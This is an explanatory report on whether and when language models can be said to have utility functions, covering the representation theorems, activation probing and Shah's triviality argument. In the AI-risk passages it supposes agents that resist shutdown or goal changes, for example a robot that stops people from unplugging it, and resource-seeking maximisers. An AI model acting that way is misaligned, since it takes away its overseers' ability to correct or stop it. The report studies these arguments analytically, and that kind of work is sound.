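# When is it legitimate to attribute a utility function to a language model policy?

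## What does it mean to say that a language model has a utility function?

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. Economists and philosophers use such functions to describe people, firms and animals. Someone who chooses tea over coffee, and coffee over water, acts as though she assigned 3 to tea, 2 to coffee and 1 to water and always chose the available drink with the highest number. Researchers now describe language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, in the same way.

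Whether a language model has a utility function matters because many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI rest on what an agent that maximises a utility function would do. Some of them, the coherence arguments, are meant to show that capable agents will come to fit that description. Even *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay that attacks these arguments, rates them a moderately important part of the basic case for existential risk from AI. For a long time the debate was about hypothetical machines, but in 2025 *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, reported that utilities had already emerged in existing models. If that is true in the sense the risk arguments need, those arguments apply to systems people use today, but much less would follow if it is true only in some weaker sense.

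### How a language model produces a choice

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive number that the model's operator sets. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

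Suppose a prompt offers tea as option A and coffee as option B and asks for one letter. The logit of "A" is 2, the logit of "B" is 0, and all other tokens have logits so low that we can ignore them. At temperature 1, the probability of A is $e^2/(e^2+e^0)$, or about 0.88. Logits of 102 and 100 would give the same probability, because only the gap between them matters. Temperature divides the logits, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap and raises the probability of A to about 0.98. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 1, and Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that only the order of the logits then matters. A very high temperature spreads the probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary, so the output is usually neither A nor B.

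A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. An operator who changes the temperature changes the policy but not the model's parameters, which are the numbers fixed by training.

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next in a huge collection of text. Predicting text well takes more than a knowledge of grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which an ex-colleague asks David for a reference for a job that David also wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some grasp of what David wants.

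Developers then train the model on human preferences. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This last step often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a reward model or a program that checks whether code runs.

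The grader's scores form a reward function, which is part of the training process. Mazeika and colleagues warn against treating it as the model's utility function, since a reward model is a kind of utility for guiding text and should not be confused with the language model's own values. The rewards shape the policy during training, but the trained policy does not necessarily contain a copy of them.

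### Ordinal, cardinal and expected utility

How much we can learn from a utility function depends on what its numbers mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. An ordinal utility function represents only this order, so the numbers 100, 2 and 1 represent the traveller's preferences just as well as 3, 2 and 1.

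Ordinal utilities cannot be meaningfully averaged, because they represent only the order of preferences. Suppose one gamble is a coin toss between prizes with ordinal utilities of 2 and 4, and another is a coin toss between prizes with utilities of 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble ranks higher. Replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps all the prizes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now ranks higher.

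A cardinal utility function also represents how large the gaps between options are. We can measure these gaps by asking the traveller to compare a guaranteed trip to Bangkok with a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. Suppose she is indifferent when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, Bangkok must have utility 4. We can choose the zero point and the unit freely, but the gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is always three times the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff.

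The calculation assumes that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. An expected utility maximiser picks the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that expected utility theory can be an account of how people should choose or of how they do choose. Saying that a language model has a utility function uses the theory as an account of how the model does choose.

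Even cardinal utilities do not allow comparison between agents. Two travellers may both give Bangkok a utility of 3/4 and rank Cardiff first, though one longs to visit Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives. Similarly, two language models that give an outcome the same score do not necessarily value it equally.

### Three claims behind one phrase

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, ask whether a person's utility function merely re-describes their behaviour or captures something real in the mind, as physics captures electrons. This report is about the same question for language models, where it helps to add a third possibility between the two.

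The weakest claim is the *description claim*, that some utility function fits the recorded choices. Testing it requires only the record. If a model picks tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea, no assignment of numbers fits, because tea would need a higher number than itself. If every pair has been compared and there are no such cycles, numbers that fit are easy to find. Because the model's answers are random draws, a researcher must first decide what counts as a preference, for example that A comes up more than half the time whichever drink is listed first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if preferences are nothing more than choices, they cover every pair automatically as long as the agent has to choose. A test that accepts only "A" or "B" forces a choice, so the test's format partly determines whether a utility function fits. The description claim also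 doesn't extend to choices outside the record. If orange juice is added to the menu, the numbers for the other three drinks don't help predict what the model will pick.

The *prediction claim* goes further, since it requires a utility function fitted to some choices to predict others. Held-out accuracy measures this as the share of choices not used for fitting that the function predicts correctly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports such a test on seven models, with pairs of outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. Mean accuracy was 94.4 per cent, and the lowest for any model on any topic was 88.9 per cent. This strongly supports the prediction claim, though the test was limited to questions of the same kind as those used for fitting.

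Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, set a harder test, though for beliefs rather than utilities. They gave models cases with an unknown answer, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease or whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and asked about each case in 16 ways. They inferred one number per case, the model's degree of belief, from some of the replies and used it to predict the others. Several of the questions framed the same decision differently. For an expected utility maximiser, acting when the probability exceeds 33 per cent, treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and taking a bet at 2:1 odds are equivalent. For the most capable models, the predictions still explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation when the kind of question, the subject area or both were new. Weaker models did much worse.

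In that study, Smolin and Wilder required the probability of acting to rise steadily with the degree of belief. If the link between this hidden number and the replies could take any shape, a single number could encode any behaviour, and a good fit would mean nothing. The same precaution applies to utilities.

The strongest of the three is the *internal-cause claim* that something inside the model represents how good the options are, and that this representation helps to produce the choice. Choices alone cannot establish this because, as Dietrich and List explain, two theories can match on everything observable and still differ on what underlies it. They add that the evidence available to a science can grow. It has grown for language models, because researchers can read a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its logits) and alter them while it runs.

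In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose between pairs of tasks, fitted a utility score to each task, and looked for a direction in the activations that predicted the scores. The direction had to pass three tests to count as a representation of value.

- It had to predict preferences on new tasks. The correlation with the fitted scores was about 0.87 for the model Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.
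- It had to move when the preferences moved. When the prompt included a line such as "you adore cheese", the readings for cheese-related tasks shifted in step with the choices.
- It had to change choices when the researchers intervened on it. They added the direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Between the strongest push against a task and the strongest push in its favour, Gemma's rate of choosing that task went from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

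Interventions of this kind are called steering. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats a consistent change in behaviour under steering as evidence that the representation causally influences the behaviour. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, because a vector can control a model's output without recreating any state that the model would compute and use unaided, and different vectors can have the same effect. The first two tests of Gilg and colleagues partly address this worry, since their direction also carries information without steering. However, the direction predicted preferences best at layer 32 of Gemma but steered choices best at layer 23, which makes it less clear that the quantity the researchers read is the one that influences choices.

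Philosophers disagree about whether the internal-cause claim is needed. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Representationalists, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe them in *Where is the Mind?*, also look for an internal state that plays the right role. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat internal representations and dispositions to act as separate lines of inquiry, and the two can give different results. A model might have an internal measure of value that changes so much with the wording of the question that no single utility function fits its choices. Another might reproduce a newspaper's restaurant rankings from memory, so that a utility function predicts its picks very well although nothing in the model evaluates restaurants.

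### What is it that has the utility function?

A utility function attributed to a language model could describe the preferences of at least four different things, and a finding about one need not hold for the others. This ambiguity rarely arises with a person.

The narrowest policy is the next-token policy. A test that asks for a single letter measures this policy at one step. Buchanan and Foster liken such one-token answers to quick, associative human judgement rather than deliberate reasoning.

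Most current systems write a lot of text before settling on an answer, so another candidate is the distribution over whole answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The two candidates can give different results. Suppose the model from the earlier example, which picks tea with probability 0.88 when it must answer at once, first writes out some reasoning. With probability 0.3 the reasoning is mostly about flavour, and the model then picks tea nine times in ten. With probability 0.7 it is mostly about staying awake, and the model then picks tea twice in ten. Overall it picks tea with probability 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41, so it now favours coffee. Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs also changed meaningfully during reasoning, and they conclude that it is sometimes useful to separate the beliefs of one running instance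 from those of the underlying model.

A third candidate is the persona, the character that a model takes on through its training or its prompt. Marks and colleagues think it may be a mistake to attribute goals and values to a language model but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, the character whose lines the model produces in a chat, much as one can discuss what a character in a story wants. The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ascribes "quasi-desires" to an entity tied to a single conversation thread rather than to the abstract model. One of his reasons, as Beckmann and Butlin report, is that the same model behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent characterisation fits it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation can pass through servers in several cities and one chip can serve many conversations at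 once.

Finally, a utility function could be attributed to an agent, which is a model together with its instructions, stored memory and tools. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that such agents can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of philosophical accounts. But an agent's apparent preferences may come from any of its parts. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the example of a commitment to privacy, which might be a policy placed in the model's context, a setting in the control software or a disabled tool. An agent might never send customer records to outsiders simply because it has no working email tool. A utility function fitted to its behaviour would then give privacy a high value, even though the model itself might not value privacy as highly.

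## What do the representation theorems prove, and what do they assume?

A utility function can describe preferences only if they fit together in certain ways. A representation theorem lists these conditions, called axioms, and proves that some utility function describes any preferences that satisfy them. The best-known example, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, covers choices between gambles with known probabilities.

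### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, which give each of a finite set of outcomes a probability. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with one prize, and a lottery can have other lotteries as prizes. Write $A \preceq B$ when the agent likes B at least as much as A, and $A \sim B$ when it is indifferent. Write $\{pA, (1-p)C\}$ for the lottery that yields A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four axioms:

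- Completeness: for any A and B, either $A \preceq B$ or $B \preceq A$.
- Transitivity: if $A \preceq B$ and $B \preceq C$, then $A \preceq C$.
- Continuity: if $A \preceq B \preceq C$, then $\{pA, (1-p)C\} \sim B$ for some probability $p$.
- Independence: if $A \preceq B$, then $\{pA, (1-p)C\} \preceq \{pB, (1-p)C\}$ for any C and any $p$.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent ranks every lottery by its expected utility, $EU(L) = \sum_k p_k\,u(O_k)$, where $p_k$ is the chance of outcome $O_k$.

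The proof uses lotteries to measure utilities. Suppose an agent prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, and we set the utility of coffee to 1 and of water to 0. Continuity guarantees that some lottery between coffee and water is as good for the agent as tea for sure. If that lottery has a 70 per cent chance of coffee and a 30 per cent chance of water, tea has a utility of 0.7. Independence then lets us replace the tea in a coin toss between tea and water with this lottery, and the agent will like the new gamble as much as the old one. The new gamble gives coffee with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and water otherwise. Every lottery over the three drinks reduces in this way to a single chance of coffee, and that chance is its expected utility.

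The theorem has consequences that a researcher can check. An agent that satisfies the axioms and values tea at 0.7 must prefer a 40 per cent chance of coffee, with water otherwise, to a coin toss between tea and water. If it chooses the coin toss, it has violated at least one axiom. The replacement step also assumes that the agent regards a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same final chances. The encyclopedia treats this assumption as technical. For a language model, the two lotteries are different prompts, and it may answer them differently.

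As with the traveller's utilities, only the unit and the zero point are arbitrary, so any $u' = au + b$ with $a$ positive represents the same preferences. We can therefore learn something about the agent from ratios between differences in utility, but not from ratios between the utilities themselves. Coffee's utility is 1.43 times tea's on the scale above, but if we put water at 5 and coffee at 25, tea moves to 19 and the ratio falls to 1.32.

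Two of the axioms are controversial even for people. One is Continuity, which seems to imply that there is some chance of death you would accept for $10. Many people deny this, but according to the encyclopedia they would cross a street, which carries some risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill. A language model with an absolute prohibition would be a harder case. If it refused every lottery with any chance of helping to build a weapon, however small the chance and however good the other prize, its preferences would violate Continuity and no utility function could represent it as maximising expected utility.

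People often violate the independence axiom in a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. Someone draws one of 100 tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 on every ticket, and the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. The second choice is the same except that those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, which leaves $2,400 on 34 tickets against $2,500 on 33. Many people take the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. Set $u(\$0) = 0$. The first choice then requires $u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.66\,u(2400)$, which simplifies to $0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500)$. The second requires the opposite inequality. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, cite experiments in which Kahneman and Tversky found that people consistently choose this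 way. Finding out whether an agent satisfies the axioms therefore requires testing it.

### Theorems that assume less, or something else

Completeness and Transitivity are enough to guarantee an ordinal utility function if the set of outcomes is finite, but they may not be enough if it is infinite. For example, an agent might choose among options that vary continuously in safety and in helpfulness, always taking the safer option and considering helpfulness only to break ties. Its preferences are complete and transitive, but no utility function represents them. Such a function would have to give the most helpful option at each level of safety a higher number than the least helpful one, so each level would span its own interval on the number line, separate from the others. Each interval would then contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more levels of safety than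 fractions.

Gérard Debreu's theorem of 1954 excludes such cases by requiring preferences to be continuous, so that a tiny change in an option never overturns a strict preference. Given a mild condition on the space of options, continuous preferences have an ordinal utility function. Continuity is unnecessary if the outcomes are finite pieces of text. One can list all finite texts, and every complete and transitive ranking of a list has an ordinal utility function, even a ranking that puts safety strictly before helpfulness. The problem returns when the options include lotteries, because an agent with such priorities violates the Continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

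Their theorem also takes probabilities as given, but most decisions don't come with any. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives them. Lara Buchak's chapter *Decision Theory*, in the *Oxford Handbook of Probability and Philosophy*, uses Savage's example of a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette. The two possible states are that the egg is good and that it is rotten. Each act assigns an outcome to each state, so breaking the egg gives a six-egg omelette if it is good and a ruined omelette if it is rotten. Savage counts one event as more likely than another for an agent who would rather stake a prize on it. Smolin and Wilder relied on a similar link when they used bets to measure models' beliefs. Savage derives a single probability function and a utility function that is unique up to unit and zero point from six axioms on preferences between acts.

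Savage's theorem assumes that there is an act for every possible way of assigning outcomes to states. With only ten states and ten outcomes, that makes ten billion acts, and many of them are absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an act that produces total bliss for everyone even in states where a meteor has wiped out the human race. A researcher can describe an impossible act to a language model and ask it to choose, but the answer might reflect only a prediction of how people usually answer such puzzles, rather than a preference.

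Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the theorem, does not separate acts, states and outcomes. Agents have preferences between propositions, and Jeffrey interprets a proposition's utility as how welcome the news would be that it is true. This suits language models, since researchers usually present outcomes to them as sentences. However, the theorem determines probabilities and utilities much less precisely than Savage's does. Suppose one assignment gives a dry day and a wet day a probability of 1/2 each, with utilities of 1 and −1. Another gives the dry day a probability of 3/4 and the wet day 1/4, with utilities of 1 and −3. If we adjust the numbers for all other propositions by the same formula, the two assignments rank every proposition identically. An agent that dreads rain but thinks it unlikely therefore has the same preferences as one that minds rain less but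 thinks it more likely. James Joyce showed that adding a separate "more likely than" relation to the preferences restores uniqueness. Researchers who use Jeffrey's theory therefore have reason to ask a model about probabilities directly, instead of inferring both beliefs and utilities from its choices.

All these theorems presuppose a complete set of preferences, which no experiment can record. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem needs only a finite list of purchases, with the prices and the bundle of goods the buyer chose each time. Choosing one bundle when another cost no more reveals a preference for the chosen one, and the preference is strict if the other bundle cost less. Afriat proved that a utility function on which more is always better fits the list if and only if no chain of revealed preferences containing a strict preference leads back to its starting point.

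Suppose tea costs $1 and coffee $2, and a buyer with $4 takes two coffees. The next day the prices have swapped and the buyer takes two teas. On each day the other bundle would have cost only $2, so the buyer has strictly preferred each bundle to the other, and no utility function on which more is better fits both choices. Without the condition that more is better, a function that gives every bundle the same number would fit any record. A researcher could test a language model for such inconsistencies by giving it budgets to spend. Passing would show that some utility function fits those purchases, but usually many do, and they can predict different choices for the next purchase.

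R. Duncan Luce, in 1959, started from probabilities of choice, which is what a language model produces. Luce's axiom says that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing tea and coffee stays the same whatever else is on the menu. If it holds, and no option has probability zero, there are positive numbers $v$ such that

$$P(a) = \frac{v(a)}{\sum_b v(b)}$$

where the sum runs over the menu, and the numbers are unique once we fix a unit. Putting $v = e^u$ gives the same form as the softmax formula. The axiom can easily fail. Suppose a person picks tea twice as often as coffee, so that $v$ is 2 for tea and 1 for coffee. If the café adds a second, nearly identical tea, with $v = 2$ as well, the chance of coffee should fall from 1/3 to 1/5. Most tea drinkers would simply divide their orders between the two teas and leave coffee at 1/3. A language model could break the axiom too, since adding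 a drink to the prompt changes the text from which it computes every logit.

### What a researcher has to add

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes a set of outcomes and a preference relation over lotteries on those outcomes. A language model instead has a vocabulary and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The theorem doesn't specify how to derive outcomes and preferences from these probabilities, so anyone applying it to a language model has to choose a method.

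Whether a model's choices satisfy the axioms depends partly on how we define the outcomes. A model asked to choose tea for a user only reads a description and writes a reply. We could treat the outcome as the reply, the user's getting tea, or the user's getting tea at eleven at night before an exam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent that compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty. Its preferences may run in a circle, and some philosophers conclude that there is no reason to expect Transitivity here. John Broome answers that if the comparison changes how the agent sees a car, the description of the option should include that. Car A as a rival to B is then a different option from car A as a rival to C, and the circle disappears. But we can then no longer predict that a preference found in one comparison will hold in another, and enough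 redescription of this sort can make any behaviour fit the axioms. We therefore have to fix the outcomes before looking at the choices.

Completeness requires the preference relation to cover every pair of outcomes. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs and infinitely many lotteries, so researchers can test only a sample and must assume the rest. Forcing the model to choose fills in the pairs tested, but it may create preferences that weren't there. The encyclopedia gives an example of a comparison that an agent arguably need not be able to make, between two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many philosophers think that rationality doesn't require Completeness. Most decision theorists, following Jeffrey, ask only that one could fill the gaps in an agent's preferences without breaking the other axioms. To tell an agent with gaps from one without,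 a researcher using forced choices needs some other sign of a gap, such as answers that flip when the options change places.

We also need a rule for turning probabilities into preferences. The obvious one is that the model prefers whatever it picks more than half the time. Suppose a model reasons before it answers, and its reasoning follows one of three lines, each a third of the time. The first ranks the drinks tea, coffee, water; the second ranks them coffee, water, tea; and the third ranks them water, tea, coffee. Overall, the model picks tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea, each two times in three. The majority rule therefore gives the model cyclic preferences, even though each line of reasoning is transitive.

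A stricter rule can produce preferences that violate Transitivity, even when the model's choice probabilities fit Luce's formula exactly. Suppose the model counts as preferring one option to another only if it picks that option at least 90 per cent of the time, and is otherwise indifferent. If it picks coffee over tea 80 per cent of the time and tea over water 80 per cent of the time, Luce's formula implies that it picks coffee over water 16 times in 17, or about 94 per cent. By the rule, the model is indifferent between coffee and tea and between tea and water, but prefers coffee to water.

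The rule matters even more for cardinal utilities. Suppose the model picks coffee over tea 60 per cent of the time and tea over water 60 per cent of the time. If we measure utility by the logarithm of Luce's numbers and set water at 0 and coffee at 1, tea lies at 0.5. But the same model might be indifferent between tea and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of coffee and a 30 per cent chance of water, which puts tea at 0.7. Both figures are valid, because the first measures how reliably the model picks an option and the second measures how much risk it accepts to get it, and no theorem implies that they agree. Anyone who reports how much a model values one outcome relative to another has to specify which of the two they measured.

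### Does a representation describe anything real?

If a researcher has made all these decisions and the axioms hold, the theorems prove that we can describe the model with a utility function. To conclude that the model has one, we also need what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Reality Condition, which says that whoever can be represented as an expected utility maximiser really is one. The theorems don't prove this condition. Meacham and Weisberg give the example of a bank machine, which we can represent as a human teller "with a tireless work ethic" even though it isn't one. Alan Hájek made a similar point in 2008, and Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, observes that nothing in the theorems indicates that the probabilities they construct must match what the agent believes.

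The utilities are unique only among functions that the agent combines by taking averages, so their uniqueness doesn't show that they are the real ones. The earlier agent had utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 for coffee, tea and water. If $v = e^u$, the corresponding values are 2.72, 2.01 and 1. Instead of averaging $u$, we can raise each prize's $v$ to the power of its probability and multiply the results, which ranks all lotteries exactly as expected utility does. But the gap between water and tea is 2.3 times the gap between tea and coffee by $u$, and 1.4 times by $v$. Lyle Zynda raised the same difficulty about beliefs in 2000. His example, as Buchak reports it, is an agent whose beliefs break the laws of probability and who does not maximise expected utility, but who has the same preferences as someone who does.

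Meacham and Weisberg add an example in which Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger but still prefers the actions that keep her safe. Because the theorem derives utilities from preferences alone, it gives him the same utilities as before. Such a condition may be psychologically impossible, but the theorem doesn't show that, so anyone who rules it out is adding an assumption about psychology.

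Others think there is nothing beyond preferences for the utilities to match. On this view, which James Dreier named constructivism, an agent's preferences define its utility function, so an agent that satisfies the axioms has one by definition. Constructivists can still hold that utilities are psychologically real. Buchak gives the example of functionalists, who believe this but also think that part of what makes something a utility is its role in preference.

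Meacham and Weisberg pose a dilemma for definitions of this kind. If the claim is that the numbers in the theorem are people's actual desires, psychology counts against it, because people break the axioms and other theories predict their choices better. Saying that the numbers are approximately right doesn't help much when a rival theory approximates better. If "utility" is just a name for whatever the theorem produces, the psychological evidence no longer counts against the claim, but we have no reason to think it concerns what people want. Suppose someone drives three miles to save on petrol and burns petrol worth more than the saving. We could make a utility function fit by crediting the driver with a passion for bargains, but it would then include all the habits and impulses that we normally distinguish from desires.

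Only part of this argument carries over to language models. The evidence that people break the axioms may not, since a model might follow them more or less closely than people do. But a study that finds a good fit for expected utility should still report how well other rules of choice fit the same answers. The objection to the definition is weaker for models, because there is less established usage about what language models want for it to conflict with. Calling the fitted numbers "utilities" therefore does little harm so long as researchers use them only to summarise or predict choices. It does harm when someone infers that the model will seek those outcomes unprompted or resist changes to its goals, because the definition alone doesn't support that inference.

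Economists have a defence of the modest use. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed explaining preference in terms of what an agent would choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Johanna Thoma and Kate Vredenburgh as recent defenders of this idea, called revealed preference, at least for empirical economics. Dekel and Lipman argue that positive economic theory, which describes behaviour rather than giving advice, aims to provide predictions and understanding. An economist can use a utility function to predict how a tax will change coffee sales without asking what goes on in the buyer's head. In much the same way, someone can use one to predict what a language model will pick from a new set of options.

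Two representations of the same complete preferences always imply the same choices, but they can differ on what will happen if a developer changes the part of a model that holds its utilities and leaves its beliefs alone. According to Meacham and Weisberg, Zynda treats rival representations as different notations for one state of mind, so that only what they have in common is real. Meacham and Weisberg think this discards too much. On Zynda's view, an agent can think one thing more likely than another, but never much more likely, which makes it hard to explain why some bets take long thought and others none. The draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that until realists can say when two representations amount to the same thing, it is unclear what someone claims by using the usual one. With a language model, researchers can at least look for evidence in the activations.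 If these held a number for each prize, and the model averaged those numbers to choose between lotteries, that would be evidence for $u$ over $v$, though both fit its choices equally well.

A different tradition, from Frank Ramsey to Donald Davidson and David Lewis, uses the theory to interpret agents. We make sense of people by finding beliefs and desires that make their actions mostly reasonable, and for Lewis it is close to true by definition that rational agents maximise expected utility. Real people sometimes fail to, so Buchak suggests interpreting their preferences as a whole: someone who gets up at seven to run most days but occasionally sleeps through the alarm still prefers to exercise in the morning. On this approach, we could still attribute a utility function to a language model that gave a few stray answers. But Buchak also warns against explaining away every violation, because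 an interpretation that counted anything the agent did as maximising expected utility would be uninformative.

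## Does every possible behaviour maximise some utility function?

If we may count anything as an outcome, including the whole course of events with the agent's own actions in it, then every deterministic policy maximises some utility function. Let a history $h$ be everything the agent has observed and done so far, and let $\pi(h)$ be the action its policy takes next. Define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(h)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

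and add up these numbers over time. The policy earns 1 at every step, and no policy can earn more than that per step. A robot that only twitches maximises the function that gives 1 for twitching and 0 for anything else.

The construction needs a small repair if the agent's actions affect how long it keeps running. Suppose the robot's battery lasts ten steps, but using one step to plug itself in would keep it running for a hundred. Twitching throughout scores 10. Plugging in once and twitching the rest of the time scores 99, so the robot that only twitches no longer maximises $U$. Instead, $U$ should assign 0 to the first step that departs from the given behaviour and to every later step. Plugging in at the start then scores 0, and twitching until the battery dies maximises $U$ again.

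A language model sampled at any temperature above zero has a stochastic policy. Softmax gives every token some probability, so if we award 1 to every token the model might emit, we award 1 to every token and all policies are equally good. But the software draws tokens with a pseudo-random number generator. If we include the generator's state in the history, the history determines the next token, and the construction works because we can award 1 to that token alone.

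This is consistent with the representation theorems, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms mostly restrict preferences between lotteries. In a world without chance, we observe only which of the possible histories a policy brings about, and we can always rank that history first. The triviality objection is that we therefore say nothing about a system when we say that it maximises utility.

### What Shah's argument refutes

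In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction against a common argument for AI risk. According to that argument, a superintelligent agent would avoid any exploitable mistake that we could notice, so by the coherence arguments it would look to us like an expected utility maximiser. Such maximisers are dangerous because survival and resources help with almost any goal. Shah accepts that the agent would look like an expected utility maximiser, but replies that the twitching robot does too, and it has no use for resources. The danger must therefore come from some further property, which Shah calls goal-directedness and does not define formally.

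A robot built to maximise its total number of twitches would plug itself in when its battery ran low, and a clever one might stop people from unplugging it. A robot that merely twitches would let its battery run down. Both maximise a utility function, so knowing that a system maximises one does not tell us which kind of system it is.

Shah makes a similar point about the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to catastrophe. If a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, changing a single history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe from 0 to 1 makes the function slightly wrong, but the worst it can lead to is a stubbed toe. The fear makes sense for errors about something broad, such as whether people want their experiences to be real, and a function that contains such concepts is already a very special one.

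The argument refutes the inference from "this agent is intelligent and coherent" to "this agent has goals of the dangerous kind", but it does not show that AI systems will lack such goals. Shah agrees that nobody would build a brilliant machine that only twitches, and expects people to build goal-directed systems, but no theorem about preferences supports this prediction about developers. Shah also expects most agents that contain an explicit utility function to be goal-directed, because a function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disputes even the narrower conclusion.

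### Restricting utility to states of the world

Some of Shah's critics replied that nobody had such strange utility functions in mind. They took the coherence arguments to concern utility functions over states of the world at a single time, which do rule out some behaviour. Suppose an agent with ten pennies pays one to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for water, and a third to swap water for tea. It ends up with the tea it started with and seven pennies. The agent has wasted three pennies if the outcome is only what it holds at the end, but if outcomes are whole histories, it may value the sequence of trades itself.

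Even then, a utility function that assigns higher utility to having less money fits the behaviour. To exclude it, we have to add that the agent prefers more money to less. Shah objects more generally that defining utility over states of the world does not make the argument work unless we describe those states coarsely, by the features that people care about. The theorems do not include that restriction, since they apply to any set of outcomes we choose.

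Restricting utility functions to states rather than histories faces a further difficulty with language models. The current state of the text in a conversation contains every token so far, so a utility function over states of the text is already a utility function over histories. The restriction excludes something only when the outcomes lie outside the transcript, such as whether the user's code runs.

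Defining utility only over snapshots of the world also excludes too much. A user may come to believe that a bridge is unsafe because a model showed her the inspection report or because it invented one. A snapshot of the bridge and her opinion of it would look the same in both cases. A model's preference against lying is about how things come about, so an account of its values that allowed only snapshots would miss it.

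### Redescribing the options

We can also make the claim trivial by redescribing ordinary options until a cycle disappears, as Broome did with the three cars. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recounts an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A friend offers you two desserts and will eat the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and the orange over a small apple. But when offered the two apples, you politely take the small one. These choices form a cycle, so no utility function over the three fruits can represent them.

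Now suppose we count taking the big apple and leaving your friend an orange as a different outcome from taking it and leaving her the small apple. Say the big apple has utility 4 if you leave her the orange and 1 if you leave her the small apple, while taking the orange has utility 3 and taking the small apple has utility 2. You then maximise utility each time when you choose the big apple over the orange (4 over 3), the orange over the small apple (3 over 2), and the small apple over the big apple (2 over 1).

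Most people would accept this redescription, because politeness is a good reason to treat what seemed to be one outcome as two. But we can't find that reason in the choices themselves. Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we cannot determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms.

The same method can make senseless choices consistent. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) describes an investor, Herb, who cares only about returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. If we count "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes, Herb's preferences no longer form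 a cycle.

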